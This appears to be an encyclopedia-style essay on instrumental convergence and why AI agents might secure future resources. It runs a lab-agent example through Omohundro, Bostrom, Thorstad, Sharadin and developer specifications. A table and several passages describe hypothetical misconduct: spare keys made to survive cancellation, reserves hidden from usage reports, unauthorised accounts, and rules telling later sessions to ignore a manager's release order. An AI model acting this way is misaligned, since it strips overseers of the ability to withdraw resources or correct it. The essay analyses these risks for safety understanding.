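# Instrumental resource acquisition by AI agents: why an agent may plan to keep its own future resources available

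## What it means for an agent to secure its own future resources

Instrumental resource acquisition means gathering and keeping money, computing power, access and other useful things for some further purpose. It is part of a wider thesis about AI called instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals share some intermediate goals because a few things are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known statements of the thesis, and both included acquiring resources among these intermediate goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also mentions information, cognitive self-enhancement and keeping options open as proposed candidates, and groups many of the candidates together as power-seeking. Power here means the range of outcomes an agent can bring about.

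An agent whose goal takes months to reach will need resources later as well as now, and it can act now to secure them. It can save some, keep an account open, or commit to a spending rule. People who run projects do all of this, and it is normally accepted. The worry with AI systems is that the same planning could lead them to keep resources against the wishes of the people in charge and, in the extreme case, contribute to disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future.

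### A year-long project

Suppose that in January a materials laboratory asks an AI agent to use simulations to find out which of 400 candidate alloys resist corrosion in seawater, and to deliver a written report by the end of December. The agent gets one account with a cloud provider and 12,000 hours of computing time, with no promise of more. It works in sessions of a few hours, perhaps three hundred over the year. At the end of each session it saves its files and writes notes, which it reads at the start of the next session. A manager at the laboratory can change or cancel the assignment.

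An *agent* here is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, similarly tells engineers that an agent observes its environment and acts to achieve its goals, and that it acts rationally when its decisions aim at the greatest success available to it, given partial information and limited resources. Because the definition includes these limits, deciding how to divide 12,000 hours among 400 alloys is part of doing the job well. Molina also records an older sense of the word, from economics and law, in which an agent acts on behalf of somebody else, the *principal*. The laboratory's system is an agent in both senses, with the manager as its principal. Its "goal" is whatever its choices reliably promote, so calling it an agent does not imply that it feels or wants anything.

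A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps with something else. If the agent's final goal is a sound report on the alloys, then having enough computing time in November is an instrumental goal. But the report is what the manager assigned, and training may have given the agent a different final goal, such as getting a high rating for the report, or something stranger. Setting computing hours aside would make sense in each case, so it is very weak evidence of which final goal the agent has.

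A *resource* is anything that can be used for many purposes, such as money, computing power, energy, data, access rights or time. An unused hour of computing is a resource, but a finished corrosion table for alloy 212 mostly isn't, because it has only one use. *Control* over a resource means being able to decide how it is used and to stop others from withdrawing it. The agent therefore doesn't control the 12,000 hours it uses. It decides which simulations to run, but the manager can close the account at any time.

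An agent's *horizon* is how far into the future it considers outcomes. If the horizon stops at the end of the present session, unused hours have no value to the agent, and it might as well use 3,000 of them on the first ten alloys. With a horizon that reaches December, it has reason to ration its hours. If the horizon runs past December, the agent would have reason to keep hours even after it has delivered the report, for purposes nobody assigned.

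The *later self* is the same agent at a later time, or a later session or copy that continues its work. The term is a manner of speaking when applied to people but close to literal for the laboratory's agent. The March session cannot ask the January session anything, may run on an updated model, and has only the files, hours, working logins and instructions that the January session left behind. It may also disregard the instructions. Anything the agent does now to prepare for November is therefore for a successor whose behaviour it can only partly predict.

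### Spending, saving, keeping access, making rules

In March the agent spends 900 hours on a batch of simulations. This is *using* a resource, because the agent keeps the results but can't use those hours again.

The agent also expects that colleagues at the laboratory will read a draft in November and ask for some simulations to be rerun with different settings, so it plans to leave 2,000 hours unspent until then. This is *saving*, and the 2,000 hours are a reserve. The reserve lasts only if the agent decides in each session not to use it.

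An agent cannot use its hours if it cannot log in. If the provider's access key expires every ninety days, the agent can renew it a week ahead or remind the manager to. This is *securing continued access*. It differs from saving because it keeps the balance usable without changing its size. Real cases often combine the two. A prepaid subscription, for example, does both, because the agent spends money now to have access in the autumn.

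The agent can also secure resources by *obliging its later self*. It writes at the top of its notes that no session may start a run that would take the balance below 1,500 hours. A lasting requirement like this on the agent's own later conduct is called a standing obligation. Goals to keep some condition true over time, and contracts with outside parties, can serve a similar purpose.

The rule differs from mere saving because it takes choices away from later sessions. Suppose that by October 1,900 hours are left, and a promising simulation would use 600. Without the rule, the October session would weigh the simulation against the likely requests in November and might well run it. With the rule, it can't run the full simulation, because that would leave 1,300 hours, below the required 1,500. It must cut the run to 400 hours or ask the manager for an exception, even though it knows more about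 the alloys than the January session did.

The same rule can also cause problems when nobody intends harm. When the November requests arrive, a floor that allows no exceptions blocks the spending it was meant to protect. After the report is finished, 1,500 hours sit idle into the new year because nobody wrote down when the obligation ends. A competent project manager would have added a release date and named somebody who can waive the rule.

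Once those problems are fixed, none of the four acts should trouble the laboratory. A manager who discovered in November that the agent had kept no reserve and let its key expire could fairly complain. The laboratory wants the agent to act with purpose and foresight, so neither quality can distinguish a harmful plan from a harmless one.

### Where permission ends

*Authorised provisioning* means obtaining or keeping resources for a task within the limits the principal has set. Obtaining or keeping resources outside those limits, for any reason, is *unauthorised acquisition*. Developers have tried to write these limits down.

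OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, bases the line on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. A model must not make accumulating "compute, data, credentials, or other resources" a goal of its own. It may consider these resources only so far as they are strictly instrumental to following its instructions. This rule allows the November reserve of 2,000 hours but would not allow the same reserve if it had no stated purpose.

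The document adds a more practical requirement that the model have an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time, money or access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. It should be written down, with entries such as a maximum cost and a latest time, and it must include a timer after which the model stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope. OpenAI prohibits acquiring resources or starting sub-agents unless the instructions explicitly authorise it, even when doing so would serve the user. In the laboratory, renewing the key is arguably within scope, since the manager provided the account for the whole year. Opening a second account is not, even if the extra hours would improve the report, but the agent can ask for permission.

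OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more weight on good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while the model stays faithful to human intent and oversight. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

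In the document that sets out the intended character and conduct of its Claude models, Anthropic says that Claude should avoid acquiring resources, influence or capabilities beyond what the current task needs, even if a user or operator tries to grant an amount that would be unsafe. Claude should also avoid actions that those in charge "would prohibit if asked", which covers the many cases that no instruction mentions. How much Claude may reserve then depends on what counts as the "current task". A reserve for November looks excessive if the task is today's session, but it is plainly part of the task if that means the year's project. The second reading is surely the sensible one, but an agent with a long horizon could stretch it to include a follow-up study, and then whatever comes after that.

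In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat exceeding the limits as a failure in itself. In their opening case, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also deletes several messages, which she had not asked it to do. The messages were all promotions, so she lost nothing of value, but they point out that being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to delete it. To make this testable, they describe each case by an "authorization contract" that lists the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that lie outside the authorisation. A run counts as complete if it meets at least one criterion, and as out of authorisation if it contains at least one of the listed actions. These are judged independently, so if the laboratory's agent opens a second cloud account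 and then delivers an excellent report, it has still broken its authorisation even though it completed the task.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that a spending limit is not enough because a successful call to an outside service can return the means for later action, such as a credential, a hosted machine, an account or another agent. Three of their hypothetical cases would pass a check on spending. In one, a task may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment is valid and within the limit, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential that gives access to external networks. In another, an agent enrols four free workers under four aliases where the policy allows one. In a third, a purchase is refunded but the credential it provided remains active. Zhu and Wang therefore propose quarantining whatever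 comes back until a separate check has established what it can do. Their point bears most on securing continued access, where an agent usually obtains a login or a key, which a budget measured in hours would not count at all.

### What would make such planning dangerous

Provisioning becomes a concern when the agent exceeds its permission, takes resources from others, or resists when the people in charge withdraw its resources. Each of these can happen with any of the four acts, as the laboratory's project illustrates.

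| Act | Exceeds permission | Takes from others | Resists withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Runs jobs on a cluster outside the assignment | Pushes other teams' jobs out of a shared queue | Burns the remaining hours on learning that a cut is coming |
| Save | Keeps hours the manager told it to return | Books shared machines it does not need yet | Leaves the reserve out of its usage reports |
| Secure access | Opens a second account in the manager's name | Copies a colleague's key | Makes a spare key that would survive cancellation of the first |
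| Oblige the later self | Signs a two-year contract with the provider | Commits another team's budget to keeping up its own reserve | Tells later sessions to keep the floor even if the manager orders its release |

The columns overlap, since an agent that copies a colleague's key has also exceeded its permission. The table separates them because an agent can harm third parties even when it has permission. If a manager tells it to fill the shared queue, the other teams still lose their hours. Resistance to withdrawal deserves the most attention, because withdrawal is the remedy for everything else in the table. A manager who finds an unauthorised account can close it, unless the agent has made closing it ineffective. An agent that has done so controls the resource rather than just using it.

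An agent can object to a correction without resisting it. Anthropic wants its models to be free to disagree through legitimate channels, as a conscientious objector would, but rules out lying, sabotage and attempts by a model to copy itself out of its developer's reach. An agent that writes to the manager, "If you cancel in October, sixty alloys will go untested", is objecting legitimately, because the manager can still cancel.

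### What could count as evidence

Nothing in the table would be a catastrophe if it happened in one laboratory. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether AI systems tend to behave this way and how much it would matter if far more capable systems did. Informal argument can show why an agent with a given goal would have reason to secure resources, but not that real systems act on that reason. Mathematical models can be used to prove what follows from exact assumptions, but not whether any trained system satisfies them. Controlled experiments record what an agent does in a built environment, which helps measure propensity (what a system tends to do when it can) as distinct from capability (what it is able to do). This requires that the agent be able to take the forbidden route, so Zhang and colleagues leave both the authorised and unauthorised paths available in their test environment. Experimenters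 can also look for causes by changing one feature at a time, though a system may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Recorded incidents can establish that something has happened without a test designed to provoke it, but they reach the public record unevenly, and investigators have to reconstruct an agent's reasons from its logs. Only expert judgement directly addresses the probability of unprecedented events such as disempowerment, and it is hard to check, partly because the experts have been reading the same arguments as everyone else.

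## The informal argument from goals to resources

The usual example of a goal that creates a need for resources is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) supposes that the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and with money it could buy chess books and hire tutors. If somebody unplugs it, it can't win any more games. The robot therefore has reason to get computing power and money, and to stop people from unplugging it, although none of these is part of its goal. The goal also includes nothing about the law or other people, so Omohundro expects such a robot to break into computers and rob banks.

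### From a goal to a need for resources

The chess robot illustrates a wider claim. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. These included resource acquisition, self-protection and self-improvement. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture on the paper, goes through the reasoning in order.

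The informal argument defines an intelligent system broadly, as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whether the system is built from neural networks or logical rules. Such a system has reason to improve its own software, because a faster algorithm would help it for as long as it runs. It also has reason to work out exactly what its goals are, because accidentally changing them while modifying itself would do lasting damage by its present standards.

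The system would then try to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because these waste resources. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller goes round in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. A system that removed all such inconsistencies would behave like the rational agent of economics. It would act as if it assigned each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

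Finally, space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, so a system of this kind would try to get more of them. If its utilities give no weight to people's welfare, it has no reason to avoid hurting people while acquiring them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, doubts that the pressure towards consistency is so strong. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by holding incoherent beliefs and avoids the effort of sorting them out. The conclusion about resources still holds if he is right, because it requires only that the agent choose actions by their expected results.

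The word "drive" can mislead, because an agent can repeatedly acquire resources without any special component that makes it do so. Bostrom notes that nobody would normally speak of a human drive to fill in tax returns, though filing them serves most people's goals. Similarly, *Instrumental convergence*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, points out that everyone on a plane has a ticket, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they all enjoy buying tickets.

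However, an agent will seek computing power only if it understands that it is a program that achieves more with more computing power, or if its training has rewarded it for getting computing power often enough to form a habit. According to the Arbital article, the machine-learning systems of 2016 fell well short of this. That judgement is out of date, since current language models can easily explain why a long project needs a computing budget.

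Most later writers discuss Bostrom's version of the argument, which combines two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* says that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. The *instrumental convergence thesis* says that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This allows some prediction even when nobody knows an agent's final goal. Self-preservation is an example. If a final goal extends into the future, an agent that still exists later can, in many scenarios, help achieve it. The agent therefore has a reason to continue existing even if it places no value on its own survival.

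Bostrom argues that a superintelligence (an AI that reasons far better than any human) would want more than a modest amount of resources, even if it had no rivals to impress. People accumulate wealth partly for status, but he gives two reasons that don't depend on it. First, advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including backup systems and defences. Second, getting more resources would take very little effort, since a single self-copying spacecraft could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better plans for that planet and to protect it.

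These reasons apply to a very unusual agent. Bostrom says that agents without such technology may often find it not worth investing anything in getting more resources, and that the same may hold for agents with equally powerful competitors. The laboratory's alloy agent is in roughly this position, because it can't make computing hours cheaply and other people already own everything it might want. For an agent like this, keeping what it has may well be a better plan than trying to get more.

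### Passing the buck

Some AI safety researchers describe instrumental goals as a way of passing the buck. When no action currently available to an agent would achieve its final goal, the agent can still leave the problem in a better state for whoever takes it over, usually its later self. The alloy agent's reserve, login and notes all serve this purpose. On this account, resources, self-preservation and better reasoning are grouped together because, for almost any goal, each leaves the successor closer to the goal or better able to reach it.

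One worry is that such an agent would prepare forever, since in every session it could leave the real work to a better-equipped successor. The researchers answer that preparation is only the part of planning that different goals have in common. When an agent sees an action that leads directly to its goal, it should take that action.

This is a good answer for a project with a deadline, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose an agent's resources grow by 10% for each step it waits, and it values a result 5% less for each step of delay. Waiting one more step multiplies the value of using the resources by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045. Waiting is therefore always better than using the resources now, so an agent that decides this way at every step never uses them. A deadline would end the waiting, and so would growth that slowed to below about 5.3% a step. The alloy agent has a deadline and its hours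 don't grow, so it wouldn't wait forever.

Habit could cause a more realistic failure. Planning takes effort, so agents use shortcuts, and an agent that has often found money useful may start to seek it without checking what it is for. The researchers accept that an instrumental goal can become a final goal in this way. A deadline would then no longer help, because the agent would still want money after the project was over.

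### What a lasting advantage is worth

Preparation has a cost now and brings benefits later, so its value depends on how much the later benefits count. A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay. Suppose an agent can pay a cost c now to get a gain g at every later step. The gain one step away is worth γg now, the gain two steps away is worth γ²g, and so on. The whole series adds up to

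g × γ/(1 − γ),

and the payment is worthwhile if this is more than c.

With γ = 0.9 the later gains are worth 9g, nine times the gain from one step, so the agent should accept any immediate loss up to that amount. With γ = 0.5 they are worth only g, and few investments will be worthwhile. The argument from goals to resources is therefore much stronger for agents with long horizons. Bostrom makes the related point that an agent with a very high discount rate would have little reason to develop technology.

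The sum assumes that the arrangement lasts. Suppose instead that the arrangement has a 10% chance of ending for good before each gain, perhaps because a manager cancels it. The gain at step t then arrives with probability 0.9 to the power t, so 0.9γ replaces γ in the formula.

| Discount factor | Value if the arrangement is secure | Value with a 10% risk at each step | Most the agent would pay to remove the risk |
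|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1g | 0.8g | 0.2g |
| 0.9 | 9g | 4.3g | 4.7g |
| 0.99 | 99g | 8.2g | 90.8g |

For the agent with the longest horizon, the risk destroys more than nine tenths of the arrangement's value. The agent would give up far more to remove the risk than the arrangement is worth with the risk in place. This is true whether it removes the risk by asking for a written guarantee or by making a spare key. Its choice between the two depends on their other drawbacks, such as the chance that somebody finds the key, and on any weight it gives to staying within its permission.

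A deadline has much the same effect as discounting. Omohundro observes that an efficiency improvement uses resources once and helps for the rest of a system's life, so it is better to make it early. Suppose the alloy agent could spend 200 hours building a tool that saves one hour in every later session. If it built the tool in the first of its 300 sessions, it would save 299 hours, a net gain of 99. If it waited until session 150, it would save 150 hours, a net loss of 50.

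Discounting does not make an agent with no deadline stop acquiring resources after a while. Bostrom explains in a footnote that resources arriving in the distant future are worth very little now, but what the agent gives up to get them also lies in the distant future and is discounted by the same factor. An investment that is worthwhile today is therefore also worthwhile a thousand steps from now if the terms are the same. The discount factor determines which investments the agent makes, but not how long it keeps making them.

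This arithmetic does not determine the value of g, which is measured in progress towards the agent's final goal. For some goals, an extra resource contributes nothing.

### Older arguments of the same form

Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, philosophers argued that people have reason to do certain things whatever their goals are. Sharadin lists several precedents in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On a common reading of Kant, people of limited strength and knowledge will sometimes need help whatever their aims are, so each has reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls based part of his theory of justice on primary goods, which a reasonable person would want whatever their idea of a good life is. Christine Korsgaard argued that all rational agents have reason to value their own capacity to set goals. Alan Gewirth similarly held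 that every agent must value freedom and well-being, because nobody can act for a purpose without them, and that consistency then requires every agent to respect them in others.

Sharadin calls these arguments optimistic. They lead to mutual aid, fair institutions and respect, while Bostrom's leads to a machine that takes everything. One explanation is that the optimists had human goals in mind. Their arguments also rely on particular circumstances. Kant's works for agents too weak to manage alone, and the people in Rawls's thought experiment choose rules without knowing what position they will hold in society. An agent that knows it can take what it needs is in neither situation. Gewirth's last step requires more than instrumental reasoning, because an agent's need for its own freedom doesn't by itself give it a reason to protect anyone else's. The precedents are good support for the idea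 that some things are useful whatever one wants, but they don't establish how an agent will treat other people to get those things.

### From useful to catastrophic

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) breaks the thesis into claims of increasing strength. *Goal Realization* is the claim that having certain things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Arguments that AI could disempower humanity by seeking power, including Joe Carlsmith's leading version, depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

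Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample to the inference that agents will pursue whatever is useful to their goals. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The example also shows that the later claims are distinct. Most people want to be paid each month, but far fewer would seek great power if it seriously harmed others. Almost nobody pursues permanent control over humanity, and most people don't even find the prospect attractive.

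This is a fair criticism of how people often present the argument. The chess robot would rob the bank because Omohundro gave it only one goal. Omohundro also says that designers should counter the drives by building in cooperative goals, and the Arbital article describes convergence as a default that has exceptions. An owner who treasures an oak tree won't cut it down for wood, even if the wood would be useful for many other possible goals. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which other goals real agents will have and how much weight they will give them.

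Defenders of the catastrophic claim usually answer that training will produce misaligned agents, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm. The known examples are much milder. One system earned reward for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys in a simple game, but when researchers moved it to levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

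The key collector deserves more attention than Thorstad gives it, because it shows a resource turning into a goal during training, as we would expect from the buck-passing account. He is right that it was a very simple system. He argues that language models are much less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people want, and he reports a test on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood the problem, but weak evidence of how it would tend to act, because it gave up nothing by answering a hypothetical question, while an agent two hundred sessions into a project may have to give up something its goal requires.

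An agent's pursuit of resources can also go beyond the ordinary and do a good deal of harm without being catastrophic, as with the alloy agent's second account. The informal argument explains why an agent with a long horizon and weak scruples might act this way, but it gives very little support to the catastrophic claim without added assumptions about what training produces.

### What it takes to promote a goal

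Thorstad mostly leaves Goal Realization alone. Sharadin disputes it, at least in the form that would make it frightening. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes its goals, almost whatever they are.
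3. It therefore has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, almost whatever its goals are.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Sharadin accepts the first premise but disputes the second, which he thinks people believe only because they have never said exactly what "promotes" means.

One family of theories holds that an action promotes a goal by making it more probable than it would be under some baseline. Sharadin considers three candidate baselines and finds a counterexample to each.

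- **More probable than if the agent did nothing.** On this view doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet a job applicant who is certain to get the post unless they interfere promotes their goal precisely by doing nothing.
- **More probable than if the agent did not take this action.** Suppose that a letter to the head of department or to the dean would secure the job, and that the applicant will write to the dean if not to the head. Writing to the head then makes no difference to the probability, so it doesn't count as promoting the goal, although it guarantees success.
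- **More probable than just before the action.** A lecturer has a 95% chance of tenure with regular publication, 75% with occasional publication and 0.1% with none. The lecturer will very probably publish regularly, so the overall chance of tenure starts at about 91%. Choosing to publish occasionally lowers it to 75%, and the theory wrongly implies that publishing occasionally works against getting tenure.

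Sharadin's remedy is to treat promotion as a comparison between two actions. Publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure when compared with never publishing, but not when compared with publishing regularly. Reasons for action become comparative too, which makes the argument about AI look different. In Sharadin's example, a man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is no reason to fear Brett unless he is likely to face that choice.

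The premise about resources now has to say what acquiring extreme amounts is being compared with. Compared with acquiring none, it does promote almost any goal, but Sharadin sees little danger in this because agents will rarely have only those two options, and society could even guarantee every agent a basic income. Having reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous, but the claim that doing so promotes almost any goal is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would defeat their own goal by becoming extremely rich.

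The other family of theories holds that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world with 99% of the grains counted fits better than a world with half of them counted. Acquiring a fortune doesn't make the world any more like one in which the grains have all been counted, so on these theories it doesn't promote the goal.

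This seems to be the weaker part of the objection. By the same reasoning, buying seeds wouldn't promote the goal of having a garden in flower, since a packet of seeds looks nothing like a garden. We can't learn much about whether agents will prepare from a theory of promotion that leaves out ordinary preparation. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the fit theory usually add probability to it in some way, and he then relies on his earlier argument about comparisons.

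### Testing the objection

The comparative point is sound, and some defenders of convergence had already accepted it. According to the Arbital article, a strategy is convergent only if the best available plan for most goals includes it. Showing that the strategy would help is not enough, since a $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. The article suggests that "acquire resources" probably passes this test because it is so general, and that narrower strategies often won't. "Acquire extreme amounts" is narrower, and acquiring a moderate amount is usually an alternative, so Sharadin is right to compare the two.

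Bostrom argues that extra resources can help even an agent with an easy goal. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could use them to check its count repeatedly. Each check would make success slightly more certain, so the agent would always have a use for more resources. But his argument assumes that acquiring them has no relevant drawback for the agent. In the break-even sum, g becomes tiny after the first few checks, and any real drawback or risk outweighs it. For easy goals, Sharadin therefore seems to be right unless the agent can get resources without working for them, in which case Bostrom seems to be right.

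Most of the worry is about open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals. Sharadin also argues that even if having extreme resources would help, trying to get them is harder and can fail in worse ways than trying to get a moderate amount.

The strength of the second reply depends on how likely an extreme plan is to succeed. Suppose that a moderate plan is certain to produce 100 units of whatever the agent wants, while an extreme plan produces 1,000 units if it succeeds and nothing if people stop it. With a 5% chance of success, the extreme plan yields 50 units on average, so the moderate plan is better. With a 20% chance, it yields 200 on average, and an agent that wants as much as possible and is indifferent to risk would choose it. An agent that needs only 80 units should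 choose the moderate plan in both cases, and becoming more capable would give it no reason to change. But greater capability would raise the extreme plan's chance of success for an agent that wants as much as possible. The reply is therefore much less reassuring about the superintelligent agents in Bostrom's argument than about agents that would probably fail.

Counting all possible goals is unlikely to show how many agents will have open-ended ones, because developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems on tasks that people want done. Some of these tasks have a natural end, such as "write a report by December", while others, such as "increase sales", don't. What an agent learns from either kind may also differ from what its developers intended. Sharadin's objection seriously weakens the claim that almost any goal would lead to extreme acquisition. A narrower claim about open-ended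 goals still stands, but it requires evidence about training, which theoretical argument alone can't provide. Sharadin also thinks that even when an agent has a reason to acquire resources, that reason is likely to be extremely weak compared with its others.

His objection is also weaker against keeping resources than against accumulating them. An agent with a long horizon will care whether the basic income continues, and somebody else can stop it. The alloy agent needs a moderate amount of computing in November, and for nearly any goal that still requires computing, it does better if the account stays open. Unlike Brett's choice, this kind of choice is common, since it arises whenever a manager moves to cancel a project. The agent can usually take a safer third option and ask the manager to reconsider, which is probably best if its goal is bounded and the manager is reasonable. Asking is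 less attractive to an agent that expects a refusal and believes it could keep the account open unnoticed.

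## Why an agent might bind its later self with standing obligations

The alloy agent's rule that no session may take the balance below 1,500 hours seems strange at first. The rule adds no hours to the account, and without it the agent could decide in each session, with newer information, whether to leave the hours unspent.

An agent gains from such a rule only if something would otherwise go wrong before November. Deciding afresh each time might take too much effort, or the later self might want something different. Several copies of the agent might interfere with each other, or a supplier might refuse to deal with an agent that can back out.

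This argument combines ideas from several fields. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that a lasting goal creates a need for resources later. Philosophers of action explain why an agent with limited time to think should treat some questions as settled, and economists explain why people might pay to restrict their own future choices. The link between a shortage of resources and an obligation comes from software engineering, where *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) describes an agent that lacks the ability or the resources to reach its goal, and so promises another agent something in return for help.

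Telang and colleagues' example of a house buyer comes closest to the whole argument. The goal of paying for a house leads to a commitment to repay a lender in instalments. That commitment leads to a standing goal of making each payment, which leads to a commitment to work for an employer who pays a monthly salary. Each new obligation secures what the previous one requires. But Telang and colleagues want to keep such goals and promises coherent in software, and the buyer has no reason to distrust their own later choices, so the example doesn't explain why such distrust would lead an agent to bind itself.

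An "obligation" here can be instrumental rather than moral. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) separates "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" from ordinary conditional duties, and interprets it as the causal claim that mingling leads to escape. A standing obligation usually begins as an "ought" of this kind, but it can outlast its purpose. For example, the house buyer still owes the lender even if he no longer wants the house.

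### Keeping a condition true

Software designers distinguish achievement goals, which end when the agent reaches some state, from maintenance goals, which require it to keep a condition true over time. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives the example of a Mars rover that always keeps enough charge to get back to its base.

*Maintenance Commitments and Goals* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2014) describes how such a goal works, building on *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Duff, Thangarajah and Harland, 2014). It represents the goal as M(x, m, s, f), where x is the agent, m the condition to maintain, s a success condition and f a failure condition. For the alloy agent, m could be "the balance is at least 1,500 hours", s "the laboratory has the report" and f "the account no longer exists".

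Most of the time the agent only monitors m. If it finds that m is false, it adopts a recovery goal, such as asking for more hours. If it predicts that m will become false, it adopts a preventive goal, such as shortening a simulation. Once m is safe, it goes back to monitoring, and it stops altogether when s or f becomes true. The rule in the alloy agent's notes had an m but no s or f, which is why 1,500 hours went unused into the new year.

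A maintenance goal can override the goal it serves. Harland and colleagues judge it rational for an agent to suspend or abandon its current task if it foresees that the task will break a maintenance condition. The rover would turn back to protect its battery, leaving its experiment unfinished. This is sensible if the rover has more experiments to do, but not on its last day of useful life, when it has no later use for the charge.

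Prevention is worthwhile when upkeep uses fewer resources than the agent would expect to spend on repairs. Suppose upkeep takes 2 units of resources at every stage and prevents a loss that would take 30 units to repair. If the chance of a loss is 10% per stage, an agent that waits uses 3 units per stage on average, so upkeep is better. If the chance is 5%, waiting uses only 1.5 units on average, and the agent should repair things when they break. The two policies use the same amount on average when the chance is 2/30, or about 6.7%. This assumes that upkeep always works and that repair restores everything. If the alloy agent let a login expire and the provider then deleted its files, the agent could not recover them, so upkeep would be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

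*Improving plan execution robustness through capability aware maintenance of plans* (White, Tate and Rovatsos, 2017) compared the two policies in a simulated delivery network. Floods, landslips and danger zones could block the trucks, and a failed action could damage a truck or destroy its cargo. One team of software agents looked ahead and changed its plans when success became doubtful, while another replanned only after an action failed. Each team attempted 100 deliveries in each of ten runs, and the experimenters varied how likely a failure was to cause damage.

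| Chance that a failure causes damage | Deliveries completed with prevention | Deliveries completed with replanning | Planner calls per delivery with prevention | Planner calls per delivery with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 95% | 61.9% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| 80% | about 95% | 26.6% | 11.0 | 19.9 |

The preventive team completed far more deliveries at both levels of risk. It needed more planning than the replanning team when damage was unlikely, but less when damage was likely, because the replanning team then had to keep planning around broken trucks. The percentages are chances of damage *after* a failure, so they can't be used directly in the sum above. The preventive team also had estimates of how likely each action was to succeed. A designer must supply these or derive them from past records, and an agent in a new situation may not have estimates as good.

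This is good evidence for planning ahead, but it doesn't show that an agent should bind itself to do so. An agent that sees a 10% risk at each stage will choose upkeep each time without a rule. A rule is useful only if the agent might later skip the upkeep or spend too much effort deciding whether to do it.

### Settling a question in advance

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) presents a philosophical theory in which intentions are parts of larger, incomplete plans that shape an agent's later reasoning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns the theory into a design for an artificial agent. For example, an agent that has decided to attend a meeting works out how to get there, ignores options that would make it miss the meeting, and plans the rest of the day on the assumption that it will attend. Wooldridge, Parsons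 and Payne (2013) teach students of AI that intentions play similar roles, and add that an agent tracks whether its intentions succeed.

An agent has reason to settle things early because thinking takes time, and the world may change while it thinks. Suppose a proper review of the alloy agent's reserve, with a new forecast of the November requests, takes one hour of computing. Repeating it in all 300 sessions would use 300 hours, a fifth of the reserve. With the rule in place, the agent only has to compare two numbers in each session.

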